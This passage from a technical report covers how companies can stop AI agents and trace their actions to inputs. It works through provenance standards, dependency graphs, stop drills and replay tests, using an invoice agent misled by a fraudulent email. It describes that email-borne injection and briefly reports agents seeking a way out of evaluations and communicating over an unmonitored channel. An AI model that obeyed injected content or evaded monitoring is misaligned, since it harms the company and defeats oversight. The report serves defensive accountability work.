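| What evidence is enough? (epistemic triggers) | A visible danger | Thresholds set in advance | Mostly whatever the company decides, and the agent may corrupt it |
| Whose knowledge counts? (epistemic standing) | Everyone's | That of certified experts and officials | Divided between the developer, the deployer and the user |

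In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It clearly had the technical means to cut off access, but that didn't settle the dispute over who should have the authority to order this, what evidence justified it, and who should have the last word on the models' safety.

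A company can settle these questions for its own agents in advance. After a refinery fire in 2012, California authorised every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge to order one. Pausing an agent is much easier to reverse than shutting down a refinery, so the invoice company could let any employee pause a run. The clerk who knows supplier 17 may be the first to recognise the fraud, and she shouldn't need the security team's agreement to pause the run. The finance manager on duty could end the run and cancel payments, and only the head of security could revoke credentials that other agents share.

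Restarting should require more evidence than stopping. Perez's model is how US regulators handled the Boeing 737 MAX. They grounded it in March 2019, within days of a second crash and before anyone had established the cause. They set no return date, and each aircraft could fly again only after its operator had completed a specified list of corrections. OpenAI, by contrast, resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026 after repairing the server, while the agents still had a reason to look for a way out.

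For the invoice agent, the conditions could be that staff have restored the supplier record, deleted the note from memory and tested the block on the false account. Someone other than the manager whose invoices are piling up should confirm this.

### How many agents can anyone stop?

The best figures cover stops during reported incidents, and most of those incidents didn't involve agents. Perez had two language models from rival companies classify 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms. Of the 1,213 cases he kept, 972 (80 percent) involved no stop. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical mechanism built into the system, and the rest came from companies, agencies, courts and service providers. In 340 of the cases without a stop, one was available but nobody used it.

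Systems that Perez classed as agentic were stopped more often, in 32 percent of cases. In 30 of the 35 agentic cases where a stop would have been possible but didn't exist, the missing element was the technology. But most of those 30 systems were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents.

The database contains only reported incidents, and an early stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news, so the 80 percent figure is not the share of all AI systems that lack a stop. The classification was also difficult. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' labels matched in about 80 percent of cases for what had stopped the system, and in about 60 percent for whether a stop had been feasible.

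The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Perez cites, reviewed 30 deployed agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Perez notes that developers disclosed almost nothing about stop features. Some agents may have stop features that their developers didn't disclose, so the Index can't show what share of the agents operators could stop.

### Running a stop drill

A company can run a drill to test how quickly it can stop its own agents. It sets up a copy of the invoice system with a simulated bank and adds a test email with false account details. The staff on duty shouldn't know when the drill will happen, since their decision to stop the agent is probably the slowest step. Some drills should take place at night or on a weekend.

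The company should also repeat the drill with a simple script in place of the model. The script ignores every stop message and keeps requesting tool calls. This tests an out-of-band stop more reliably than a drill with a model, which may happen to obey the messages. Testing whether a capable agent could get around the stop still requires skilled testers.

| Measure | How to take it | Likely cause of a poor result |
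| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to stop | Time from the first action based on the test email to the last action by any part of the run, with each of the four parts timed separately | Unclear authority, if the decision takes longest |
| Surviving processes | Compare everything still running, queued or scheduled with the record of what the run started | Subagents or jobs missing from the record |
| Actions after the stop | Count the actions in the simulated bank's log after the harness confirmed the stop | A tool that keeps working after cancellation |
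| False stops | Count how many harmless runs were stopped per 1,000 during a month of ordinary work | Limits or monitors that are too sensitive |

One possible target, from Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents, is for staff to be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. An agent that takes 12 actions a minute can take 720 in that hour, so a company whose agents make payments needs a much stricter target.

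The drill should continue for some time after everything appears to have stopped. In 2013 a parked oil train caught fire at Nantes, Quebec, and firefighters shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes, and as the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, derailed and killed 47 people. Testers of an agent should wait until retries and scheduled jobs would have run, then check the bank's log again.

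One successful drill is weak evidence that the stop works. Even after 20 successes in a row, the stop could still fail as often as about one time in seven (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). The company should therefore repeat the drill often and vary when the stop arrives, for instance during a payment, while a subagent is starting, or while the harness is waiting to retry a call.

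## What must be recorded to link an action to its input?

A stop drill compares whatever is still running with a record of what the run started. Ordinary monitoring software can produce that record because it logs which step called which. But this doesn't show which actions came from email 17, so the employee also needs a record of how data moved between the steps.

### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. In its format, a trace is a set of spans that share a trace identifier. Each span describes one operation, such as a model call, and records the operation's start and end times, the span's own identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the span for the operation that called it. The parent identifiers arrange the spans in a tree.

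When one machine sends work to another, the receiving machine needs the trace identifier to add its spans to the same tree. The W3C Trace Context standard puts the trace identifier and the calling span's identifier in a short header on each request. The receiving software copies the trace identifier into its own spans and records the calling span as their parent. It sends a similar header with any requests it makes.

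OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to the things an agent does, such as calling a model, retrieving documents and running a tool. Part of the trace for the invoice run could look like this:

| Span | Operation | Parent | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Main agent starts | None | 10:30:00 |
| B | Reader starts | A | 10:30:05 |
| C | Reader calls the model | B | 10:36:40 |
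| D | Updater starts | A | 10:30:06 |
| E | Updater calls the model | D | 10:38:00 |
| F | Updater runs the tool that changes a supplier record | D | 10:38:05 |

This trace shows which subagent changed the record and when. It also helps with stopping the run, since everything the main agent started should appear below span A. But the reader subagent sent the false account number to the updater in a message, and the tree connects those two subagents only through A because parent identifiers record calls rather than the movement of data. Developers can add links between spans, but a link alone doesn't show what content passed between them.

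In OpenTelemetry, a span can also record the agent's name and version, the model requested, the model that answered, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. The messages sent to the model and its standing instructions are opt-in because prompts can contain personal data, confidential documents and passwords. Unless someone turns these fields on, the trace would show that the reader called a model at 10:36:40 but would contain nothing of email 17.

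Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Sampling works well for measuring speed but poorly for accountability, because a company that keeps one trace in ten would probably have no trace of the run that handled email 17.

### Entities, activities and agents

PROV is a standard for describing how data was produced, published in 2013 by the web standards body W3C. It has three main classes, as Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues explain in *PROV-AGENT* (2025). An entity is a piece of data, such as an email. An activity is a process, such as a tool call. An agent is a person or piece of software responsible for an activity, so in PROV the employee is an agent too.

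PROV connects these classes with a small set of relations. An activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, and an activity "was associated with" an agent. These relations supply the path missing from the tree of spans. The reader's model call used email 17 and generated a message. The updater's model call used that message and requested a tool call, which generated a new version of the supplier record.

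PROV is older than today's AI agents and has no special classes for prompts or models, so Souza and colleagues added them. In their extension, a model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. A tool call can be "informed by" one or more model calls, and the resulting decision is an entity. Developers add a line of code above each tool to record its inputs and outputs, and send model calls through a wrapper that saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings.

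The example in *PROV-AGENT* is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, sensors send data to a supercomputer. A physics model there simulates several ways to print the next layer, and another program scores them. An agent sends the scores, its earlier decisions and guidance from the users to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which chooses an option. Each decision influences the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice may affect much of the part.

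If the decision for layer 2 looks wrong, a researcher can trace it back to the tool call, the prompt and the response, and then through the scores and the simulation to the sensor data. She can also trace it forward to the later layers it influenced. Souza and colleagues tried such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. Their trial shows that the queries are possible, but it didn't measure how often the record was complete or correct. The only details their software saves about an agent are its name and identifier, so the record wouldn't show that someone had changed the agent's configuration halfway through a print.

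The harness also needs to divide the data finely enough. If it saves a prompt containing 40 emails as a single entity, every decision based on that prompt traces back to all 40, so each email needs to be its own entity.

### Nine ways one thing can depend on another

The relation "used" is weak, because a model may receive a document and ignore it. Wang and colleagues therefore define nine relations, some of them taken from PROV, and group them by the evidence that establishes them. The table applies these relations to the invoice run, and its last column shows whether the harness logs each link, a person or model infers it later, or the agent declares it.

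| Evidence needed | Relation | Example | How the link gets into the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the harness did | Use: a step received some content | The updater's model call received the reader's message | Logged |
| What the harness did | Generate: a step produced some content | The reader's model call produced that message | Logged |
| What the harness did | Update: a new version replaced an old one in the same place | The false account replaced the old one in the supplier record | Logged if the database keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
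| A comparison of the two contents | Derive: one content is a copy or reworking of another | The account number in the message came from email 17 | Inferred or declared |
| A rerun without the source | Trigger: the source made a step happen | The message made the updater change a record | Logged if the harness starts the step automatically, otherwise inferred |
| A rerun with the source removed or changed | Depend-on: the source affected how a step was done | With the old account on file, the payment would have gone there | Inferred |
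| A judgement about meaning | Support: one content is a reason to accept another | An invoice for $900 supports the claim that the company owes $900 | Inferred or declared |
| A judgement about meaning | Contradict: two contents can't both be true | The supplier says by phone that it hasn't changed banks | Inferred or declared |
| A judgement about meaning and authority | Invalidate: newer evidence makes something unusable | The phone call invalidates the note in memory, which still exists | Inferred or declared |

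None of the nine means "came earlier", since order in time doesn't establish dependence. The absence of a link is also weak evidence of independence because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it means only that nobody has established a dependency. The employee can rule out email 18 only if the harness recorded every message between the subagents, since an unrecorded message could be the reason the link is missing.

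"Use" covers too much, because a step may receive ten documents and depend on only one. This is often acceptable in an emergency, since the employee would rather check too many actions than miss one. But more detailed logging won't shorten the list of actions to check. Wang and colleagues advise logging at the level of steps and spending the money on the ability to rerun a step, which is discussed in a later section on causes.

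The test for support takes the source's content as given, so email 17 supports the claim that the supplier has a new account even if that claim is false. To show that the email is untrustworthy, the record needs a separate label for where the email came from.

Declared links are the weakest because a model can cite a document it didn't use, or act on a note it never mentions. In the printer example, the researcher looks for the reason behind a decision in the model's response, so she finds a declared link, even though the harness logged the response accurately.

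There is little evidence on how well any system records these relations. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries, and those that supply correct answers for any of the nine relations do so for only one. Even a good test would be hard to score, because reasonable people can draw different graphs of the same run. For instance, they may disagree on whether an agent acted because of a new message or an earlier plan of its own.

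### What to save for each action

Alnasir (2026) writes in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that recording that task B followed task A is not enough to explain why B ran instead of C. He says the record must identify, at a minimum, the model version, the input, the decision rule or threshold, and the branch taken. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) call for a chain linking the source data to the action and its effect, with a separate entry for each handoff between agents.

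No common schema for this exists yet. The fields below are a reasonable minimum for one action, filled in for the changed supplier record.

| Field | Entry | What the employee can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Action 212 at 10:38:05, by the updater | Find the action in the trace |
| Exact context | The full text the model received: standing instructions, task, message 96 from the reader, and the current supplier record | See everything that could have influenced the action |
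| Model and settings | Model version, temperature, list of available tools | Rerun the step |
| Source of each instruction | "Keep supplier records up to date" from the company; "change supplier 17's account" from message 96 | Separate the company's orders from a stranger's |
| Permission | The updater's login, which can edit supplier records | Decide what to revoke, and check what else the login changed |
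| Tool arguments | Supplier 17, account ending 4471 | Search for the false account elsewhere |
| Result | The database confirmed the change at 10:38:06 | Distinguish a completed change from an attempted one |
| Change made | Version 4, account ending 4471, replaced version 3, account ending 8820 | Restore the old account |
| Approval | None, as no rule required it | See whether a check failed or was missing |

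The harness should save the context just before it sends the prompt, after any shortening or rearranging, because a prompt rebuilt later from the conversation may differ from the one sent. The permission field should name the login but never contain the password, because many people may be able to read the record.

To preserve the exact prompt for every step, the harness can save each piece of text once and list which pieces each prompt contained and in what order. This takes much less space than saving every prompt in full, since each one repeats most of the one before. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 100 steps produce prompts totalling 5.05 million tokens, about fifty times the 100,000 in the conversation itself.

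### From the supplier record back to email 17

With these fields, the employee can trace the false account in four steps:

1. The supplier record shows that version 4 introduced the account ending 4471. The "change made" field leads her to action 212.
2. The tool arguments of action 212 contain the full account number. In the text that the updater's model received, this number appears only in message 96.
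3. Message 96 has its own entry, which shows that the reader's model call at 10:36:40 produced it. The prompt for that call contained emails 1 to 17, and the number appears only in email 17.
4. Email 17 came from outside the company, so the trail ends with its sender's address, its arrival time and the identifier that the mail system gave it.

The harness and the database logged which step produced the message and which step changed the record. The employee inferred the link between the two steps by matching the account number. That inference is strong, because a long number is very unlikely to appear in both places by chance. But it establishes only where the number came from, not whether some other part of the prompt led the updater to use it.

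The search would be harder if email 17 had asked the agent to skip the usual check on new accounts. The agent might then have skipped the check without copying any of the email's text. The employee would still have a "use" link, because the agent's prompt would contain the email, but would have no number to match.

### Where the links break

Compaction, which Summer Yue suspected in the case of her email agent, is a common weak point. If the harness doesn't record what went into the summary, later actions can't be traced past it. If it does, and the summary covers all 40 emails, every later action traces back to all 40. The employee could still match an account number to an email, but not a sentence such as "Supplier 17 has moved banks", which may not appear in any of them. Wang and colleagues describe tracing content through such rewording as an open problem. The harness can reduce the problem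 by summarising each supplier's emails separately and keeping the originals.

A note in long-term memory may outlast the record of where it came from. Next month's run will have a new trace identifier, and its trace will show only that the agent read a note containing supplier 17's account. The note must therefore include its own history. Wang and colleagues recommend saving when a note was written, which agent wrote it, what evidence the agent relied on, how it transformed that evidence, and any later revisions. The trace of the run that reads the note should record that the agent read it and what the agent used it for.

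Today's memory systems don't go that far. In the survey's ratings of seven systems, all at least partly supported writing and retrieving notes, but none fully handled conflicts between notes or checked notes against evidence. Deletion schedules can also break the note's link to email 17 if the company deletes traces after 30 days but keeps notes indefinitely. The company should keep a note's source for at least as long as the note.

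Files shared between runs cause a similar problem within a single day. Suppose the agent saves the new account in suppliers.csv, and another run overwrites the file an hour later. A record that names only the file can't show which contents a third run read. The harness should also save the identifier of the run that wrote the contents and a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the contents that changes whenever they do. This works only for reads and writes that go through the harness. If the agent runs a program, the harness may log the command but not the files that the program opens, so the operating system has to record those.

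The harness can't attach such a record to content that moves through a channel nobody monitors, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July 2026. The link is also lost when a colleague reads the false account on a screen and types it into another system.

The trail is also hard to follow into other organizations' systems. The company can send its trace identifier to the bank, but it can't make the bank store it or share its logs. The practical solution is to save an identifier that both sides keep, such as the bank's payment reference or the idempotency key. Hugging Face and OpenAI similarly connected their investigations through credentials and addresses that appeared in both companies' records.

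Even the record of which model ran may rely on another party's report. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the one that ran the model, because some services pass requests on to others. The model name in the reply and the server address can help identify the actual provider.

### How settled are the conventions for AI agents?

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are usable, but the project labels them "Development", meaning that they can still change. Of the 11 fields it lists for creating an agent, only the error type, server address and server port are stable, and none of these is specific to AI.

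The names have changed often. Greptime (2026), which makes a database for monitoring data, lists changes to the AI conventions in five consecutive releases, from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions have since moved to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, describes this repository as still in development and evolving independently.

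Older tools may keep the old field names, because OpenTelemetry tells developers whose tools use version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep that version as the default and offer the latest as an option. Two tools in one company can then use different names for the same field, so a search for the new name will miss records that use the old one. A company that starts recording now should save the version of the conventions with every trace, especially if its agents keep notes that they may read years later.

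## How does a dependency graph show what to stop, keep or redo?

The employee traced the false account back from the supplier record to email 17. To decide what to stop, she has to trace forward from email 17 to everything it affected. In an ordinary agent loop, she would have to reconstruct many of those links. Dependency-graph execution, which Rosen and Rosen proposed in May 2026, avoids this because every step declares its inputs in advance and may read nothing else.

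### How each step gets its identity

The work forms a graph whose nodes are steps. An edge from step u to step v means that v may use u's output. Each step publishes one output for later steps. The edges never form a cycle, so no step depends on its own output. The harness starts a step once its inputs are ready, and it can run independent steps at the same time.

The harness also computes an identity for each step:

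k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u : u ∈ pred(v)})

- v is the step, and k_v is its identity.
- σ_v is the step's specification, such as its instructions and the model settings.
- x_v is a fingerprint of the step's resolved inputs, meaning the actual contents it receives and not just their names.
- pred(v) is the set of steps that feed directly into v, so {k_u : u ∈ pred(v)} is the set of their identities.
- h is a hash function, which computes a single fingerprint from all of this.

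Each step's identity includes the identities of the steps before it, so changing one step changes the identity of every step downstream. If a step's identity matches one from an earlier run, the harness restores the saved output without calling the model; otherwise, it runs the step again. This avoids repeating identical model calls but doesn't make the model itself predictable.

### The invoice run as 82 steps

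Suppose the company rebuilds its invoice agent this way. Forty steps each extract the details from one email, and 40 more each update one supplier's record. One step draws up the payment schedule from all 40 records, and a final step writes a report on the schedule. When the employee withdraws email 17, extraction 17 has an empty input, and four identities change.

| Step | Why its identity changes |
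| --- | --- |
| Extraction 17 | Its input, email 17, is gone |
| Update 17 | The identity of extraction 17 has changed |
| Payment schedule | The identity of update 17, one of its 40 predecessors, has changed |
| Report | The identity of the payment schedule has changed |

The other 78 steps keep their identities, so the harness can reuse their results.

In the ordinary loop, the reader handled all 40 emails in one conversation, so the text of email 17 was still in its prompt when it read emails 18 to 40. The employee can't rule out that email 17 influenced what the reader extracted from those later emails. She would have to recheck 50 steps instead of four: 24 extractions, the 24 updates based on them, the schedule and the report.

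The payment schedule is a weak point in the new design because it is one step with 40 inputs, so a single bad email puts every supplier's payment in doubt. If the company split it into 40 steps, one per supplier, the graph would have 121 steps. Withdrawing email 17 would still change only four identities. The other 117 steps, including the payments to the 39 honest suppliers, would be unaffected.

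### Searching forward from email 17

The affected set is everything downstream of the bad input. A program can find it with a forward search:

1. Start a list that contains only email 17.
2. Take an item off the list and mark it.
3. Add everything directly downstream of that item that isn't already marked. For an email or an artefact, this means the steps that use it. For a step, it means the artefacts and actions it produced.
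4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The marked items are the affected set. If several emails are bad, the program searches from each one and combines the results. The search can also cross from one run to another. For example, if update 17 saved the note in memory and a run next month declares that note as an input, the search will reach that run.

| What the search finds | In the invoice example | What the employee does |
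| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked step, running now | The report | Halts the process that is running it |
| Marked step, not yet started | Next month's step that reads the note | Prevents it from starting |
| Marked artefact | The supplier record, the schedule and the note | Quarantines it, so that it remains as evidence but no step can read it |
| Marked action outside the company's files | One sent payment and two queued ones | Cancels it or takes a compensating action |
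| Unmarked step or artefact | The other 39 extractions and 39 updates | Keeps it |

The declared graph includes steps that haven't started, whereas a trace contains only what has already happened. The employee can therefore use the graph to block a payment step before it runs. To stop a step that is already running, she also needs to know which process is running it and whether the same process is running unaffected steps.

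### When the search marks too much or too little

An item downstream of a bad input may still be correct, because other evidence may support it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method for agents with long-term memory. The method marks everything downstream of the faulty memory, then keeps any marked conclusion or plan that also has a trusted source outside the marked set. It deletes the faulty memory, quarantines unsupported memories derived from it, and reruns only the steps that matter to the final answer.

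The researchers tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, each with one or more planted faulty memories. The table compares the method with three alternatives. A fault counts as "returned" if the agent again gave a wrong answer when they repeated the last request with the repaired memory.

| Repair method | Answer corrected | Fault returned, among corrected cases | Steps rerun | Model calls per case |
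| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, then rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 5.7 |
| Search, then rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 75.5% | 24.0 |
| Ask a language model what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 9.8 |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 4.0 |

The selective method corrected the most answers in this comparison and used fairly few model calls, but the fault returned in more than a quarter of the cases it had corrected. That may be acceptable for a shopping recommendation. But a returning fault could lead the invoice company to pay the fraudster again, so the broader rerun is probably worth four times as many model calls.

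The rule for keeping marked items is also too lenient for payments, because it keeps a plan even if a single trusted source supports only part of it. A plan to pay supplier 17 might take the amount from a genuine purchase order and the account from the false record, and the rule would keep the plan because of the purchase order. A payment should need trusted support for both the amount and the account. The test also supplied every method with a list of the faulty memories, which in practice somebody has to find first.

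A missing link in the graph is more dangerous than an unnecessary one because it can leave a fraudulent payment in the queue. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a rollback is complete only with respect to the descendants that someone has discovered, which can include summaries, search indexes, cached plans and permissions. An operator who repairs everything on an incomplete list may wrongly believe that the rollback is finished.

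An ordinary log of tool calls won't fill gaps in the dependency graph because it doesn't contain the graph's edges, as *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out.

### Two experiments with a policy memo

Rosen and Rosen tested their design on a memo about whether a health system should offer more appointments by phone or video. They compared three set-ups, all using GPT-5.2. One loop received the old memo, the current source documents and a normal request to update the memo. A second loop also received a description of what had changed. The third set-up used the dependency graph and the saved artefacts to work out which steps to rerun.

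In one experiment, the new material was about recruiting medical staff. The memo didn't depend on it, so the correct response was to leave the memo unchanged. In the other, someone edited the criteria behind the recommendation to require that the expansion not increase the budget in its first year. The correct response was to update the implementation plan and the memo but leave the earlier evidence as it was.

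| Experiment and measure | Loop | Loop told what changed | Dependency graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiting: memo preserved exactly | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Recruiting: irrelevant material added to the memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Recruiting: input tokens | 11,655 | 11,694 | 382 |
| Recruiting: time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Budget rule: memo includes the rule | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
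| Budget rule: consistency between the memo and the artefacts behind it (maximum 1.00) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Budget rule: input tokens | 11,404 | 11,464 | 8,461 |
| Budget rule: time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

Judged by the final memo alone, all three set-ups did equally well in the budget experiment. But in both loops, the supporting documents no longer fully agreed with the memo, so a later agent could work from outdated criteria in them. The graph took about twice as long in this experiment because it reran the affected steps one after another.

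The perfect preservation in the recruiting experiment is less impressive than it looks, because the harness restores any step whose identity hasn't changed. The memo should therefore stay identical whenever the graph is correct. The experiment shows that the mechanism worked, but developers still have to get the graph right. The loops also never received the graph, and Rosen and Rosen acknowledge that a loop that tracked its documents better might narrow the gap.

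Each set-up was repeated only three times, so the difference between 2 and 3 contaminated memos could easily be chance. Both experiments used the same scenario, and both authors work at the company ThruWire. Neither experiment involved a malicious input, a payment or a process that someone had to stop, so they are only indirect evidence about the employee's problem.

### Checking an action before it runs

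Rosen and Rosen use identities to determine what to reuse or rerun, while *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) uses identities to control whether an action runs at all. Pollard is a software library that developers wrap around chosen model calls and tool calls. The agent keeps its ordinary loop, so developers don't have to specify the whole graph beforehand.

Before each step, Pollard computes an identity from the step's input, its kind, the attempt number and the identity of the parent step it follows. It checks that the tool and its arguments match a registered description, and that the step complies with the company's policy and budget and has any required approval. If a check fails, Pollard records a refusal and doesn't run the step.

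The refusals are useful evidence of what an agent attempted, even though the actions were blocked. Each one holds only a fingerprint of the request, so the employee could confirm that the agent had tried to send a particular payment order but couldn't read the account number from the fingerprint. She could also add a rule to the policy check that stops the affected work by refusing any step in the affected set.

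Including the parent in the identity prevents the system from reusing an outdated result. Suppose the agent looks up supplier 17's account while the record is false, and again after someone has corrected it. Both tool calls are identical, so a system that reuses results whenever the arguments match would return the false account again. With Pollard, the second lookup follows different steps, so it gets a different identity. In the tests, reusing results based on arguments alone caused 930 unsafe matches.

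Pollard also has a strict replay mode, which returns saved results and never makes the original call. It made no outside calls in 155 tests. An investigator could therefore replay the run without sending a second payment.

A Pollard step can have only one parent, so the record is a tree. This doesn't suit the payment schedule, which depends on 40 updates. The developer would have to list the other 39 in the step's input, and a search that followed only the tree's branches would miss them.

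Pollard also can't control or record calls that bypass it. When the researchers wrapped only the model calls, all 120 tool calls were missing from the record. Pollard's use with commercial models is still immature, and 128 of the first 162 trials ended in compatibility errors.

### Which version is current?

After the employee corrects the supplier record, the false version still exists in the history, and perhaps in memory. A later run therefore needs a record of which version to use. The companion paper *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) calls this record artefact lineage. The lineage shows which artefacts exist now, what each one replaced and what depends on it.

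In this model, every artefact has a role, such as "payment details", a scope, such as "supplier 17", and a status of active, superseded or historical. An additive update, such as a new invoice, leaves earlier artefacts valid. When an update replaces an artefact, as when the corrected account replaces the false one, the system marks the old version as superseded and invalidates everything that depended on it. Later steps look up the active payment details for supplier 17, and if two artefacts match, the system reports a conflict instead of choosing one.

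This would expose the note in the agent's memory only if the company had stored the note as payment details for supplier 17. If the note is plain text in a separate memory, there is no conflict to report, and both accounts remain in use.

Developers also have to decide how finely to divide the artefacts. Very large artefacts hide useful detail, while very small ones are hard to manage. The paper suggests making something a separate artefact if later steps will use it, people will want to review it, or it is likely to change. A supplier's bank details meet all three conditions.

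The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes two measures that a company could use in a stop drill. If R is the set of artefacts a system revised and G is the set it should have revised, then

precision = |R ∩ G| / |R| and recall = |R ∩ G| / |G|

In the ordinary invoice loop, the employee rechecks 50 steps, including all four affected ones, so step-level recall is 100 percent but precision is only 8 percent. After a fraud, recall matters more, but low precision slows the clean-up and leaves honest suppliers waiting.

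### Lessons from build systems

Programmers have used dependency graphs since the 1970s in build systems, which turn source code into finished programs. In the build system Make, a developer lists each task's inputs. When a source file changes, Make reruns only the tasks downstream of it. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) calls a build system minimal if it runs each task at most once per build, and only when something the task depends on has changed.

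Some build systems can stop even earlier. Suppose supplier 12 resends an invoice with a different greeting but the same details, and the harness reruns extraction 12. Because the result is the same as before, Shake and Bazel would stop there, which Mokhov and colleagues call early cutoff. Under Rosen and Rosen's formula, the identity of extraction 12 has changed, so update 12, the schedule and the report would also run again.

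Mokhov and colleagues also warn that identifying a result only by its original inputs is unsafe if a task can give different results from the same inputs. Language models often do this. If extraction 17 ran twice on the same email and misread one digit the second time, both runs would have the same identity. The harness can guard against this by including a fingerprint of each step's actual output in the next step's x_v.

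Build systems also show how easily people leave out a dependency. *LaForge* (2021) describes a build system that traces what each command does, so developers don't have to declare dependencies. An operating system that records which files an agent's step opens could also block any file the step hasn't declared. An undeclared input in a software build may produce an outdated program, but in the invoice run it could keep a payment to the fraudster out of the affected set.

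### Can an agent still choose its own steps?

The main objection to declaring steps in advance is that agents are useful because they decide what to do as they go. If an invoice is missing a page, the agent might search old emails, ask the supplier for another copy or consult a colleague. No developer can list every possibility. Rosen and Rosen accept that free loops may be better for open-ended discovery and problems nobody has clearly defined yet.

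A graph can still change after the run starts. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) distinguishes systems that fix the graph before deployment, systems that create one for each run, and systems that revise it during the run. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), a language model writes the plan, and the graph stays fixed until the model issues a new version. Shake, a software build tool, similarly lets a task read a file, discover from its contents that it needs others, and wait while Shake brings those up to date. Shake saves the links it discovers.

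Links recorded during the run are as good as links declared beforehand for tracing past harm, provided the harness captures every link. Recorded links are less useful for preventing the next action, because the employee can't block a step the agent hasn't yet planned.

A free loop can also run inside a single declared step. Rosen and Rosen allow a step to contain several model calls and checks, as long as the model can't create new steps in the graph or read undeclared results from other steps. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a similar arrangement where a fixed graph connects unpredictable subagents and controls their irreversible actions. Extraction 17 could then be a small agent that rereads the invoice, tries different tools and corrects its own mistakes. The harness would still record the step's inputs and outputs.

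The boundary is more informative when the inputs are narrow. If extraction 17 is allowed to search the company's whole mailbox, the whole mailbox becomes its input, and a change to any email puts the result in doubt. A loop that can send messages or payments within a step can cause harm before the step publishes anything, so those actions need their own steps, with a check before each one.

This reply to the objection is convincing for invoices, because the work has the same structure every month and the dangerous actions are few and easy to name. It is less convincing for an agent investigating an unfamiliar software fault, because the agent may need to read almost anything. A company would do better to let that agent work freely on a copy of the system, record what it reads, and require a declared step before any change reaches the real system.

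## When an agent read many inputs, which one caused the action?

An agent that works freely may read dozens of documents before it acts, and a complete record lists all of them as possible causes. Suppose the invoice company uses a simple agent that puts all 40 emails into one prompt, and the model replies with a tool call that changes supplier 17's account. The harness accurately logs 40 "use" links to that tool call, one per email. The new account number matches the one in email 17, but that shows only where the number came from. Another email may have led the agent to skip its usual check on new accounts.

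The employee can stop the damage without knowing which of the 40 emails caused the action, by holding everything downstream of any of them. She needs to know later, when she decides whose payments to release and which safeguard to repair.

A model can reply differently to the same prompt, so the useful question is how much an input changes the chance of an action:

effect = P(action with the input) − P(action without the input)

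An effect of 0 means the input makes no difference to the probability of the action, and an effect of 1 means the action always happens with the input and never without it.

### Measuring the effect of email 17

The harness saved the prompt, the model version and the settings, so a developer can replay the decision. He connects the agent to simulated tools to protect the real records. He runs the original prompt 20 times and counts how often the model puts a wrong account number into supplier 17's record. Then he removes email 17 and runs the prompt another 20 times. The model enters a wrong number in 18 of the 20 replays with the email and in 1 of the 20 without it, where it copies another supplier's number by mistake. The estimated effect of the email on the probability of a wrong number is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

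The 20 unchanged replays are needed to estimate how likely the action was, because the original run shows only that it happened. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restarted failed agent runs from a random step without correcting anything, and 27.7 percent of the restarts succeeded. Without that comparison, a correction that had no effect would have seemed to work about that often.

With only 20 replays on each side, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.58 to 0.93. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many replays. The interval is still far from zero, so email 17 clearly matters. The replays are also evidence about the one change that really happened, because at least 0.85 / 0.90, or about 94 percent, of the false changes that occur with email 17 in the prompt would not have happened without it.

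Testing one suspect email takes 40 replays. Testing all 40 emails takes 820, because the same 20 unchanged replays can serve for every comparison. If the prompt is 20,000 tokens long, the model has to read 16.4 million tokens. If each test wrongly implicates an email 5 percent of the time, testing all 40 will also produce about two false positives among the 39 that didn't cause the action.

The developer also has to decide what to put in the email's place. Deleting it would shorten the prompt and move the later emails, which could also affect the model, so he might substitute harmless text of the same length. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists this substitution among four ways to alter an agent's history. The others are correcting an error, inserting one, and attributing the same words to a different source. Each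 tests something different. For example, if the false details still work when attributed to the company's own staff, a filter on outside email won't be enough.

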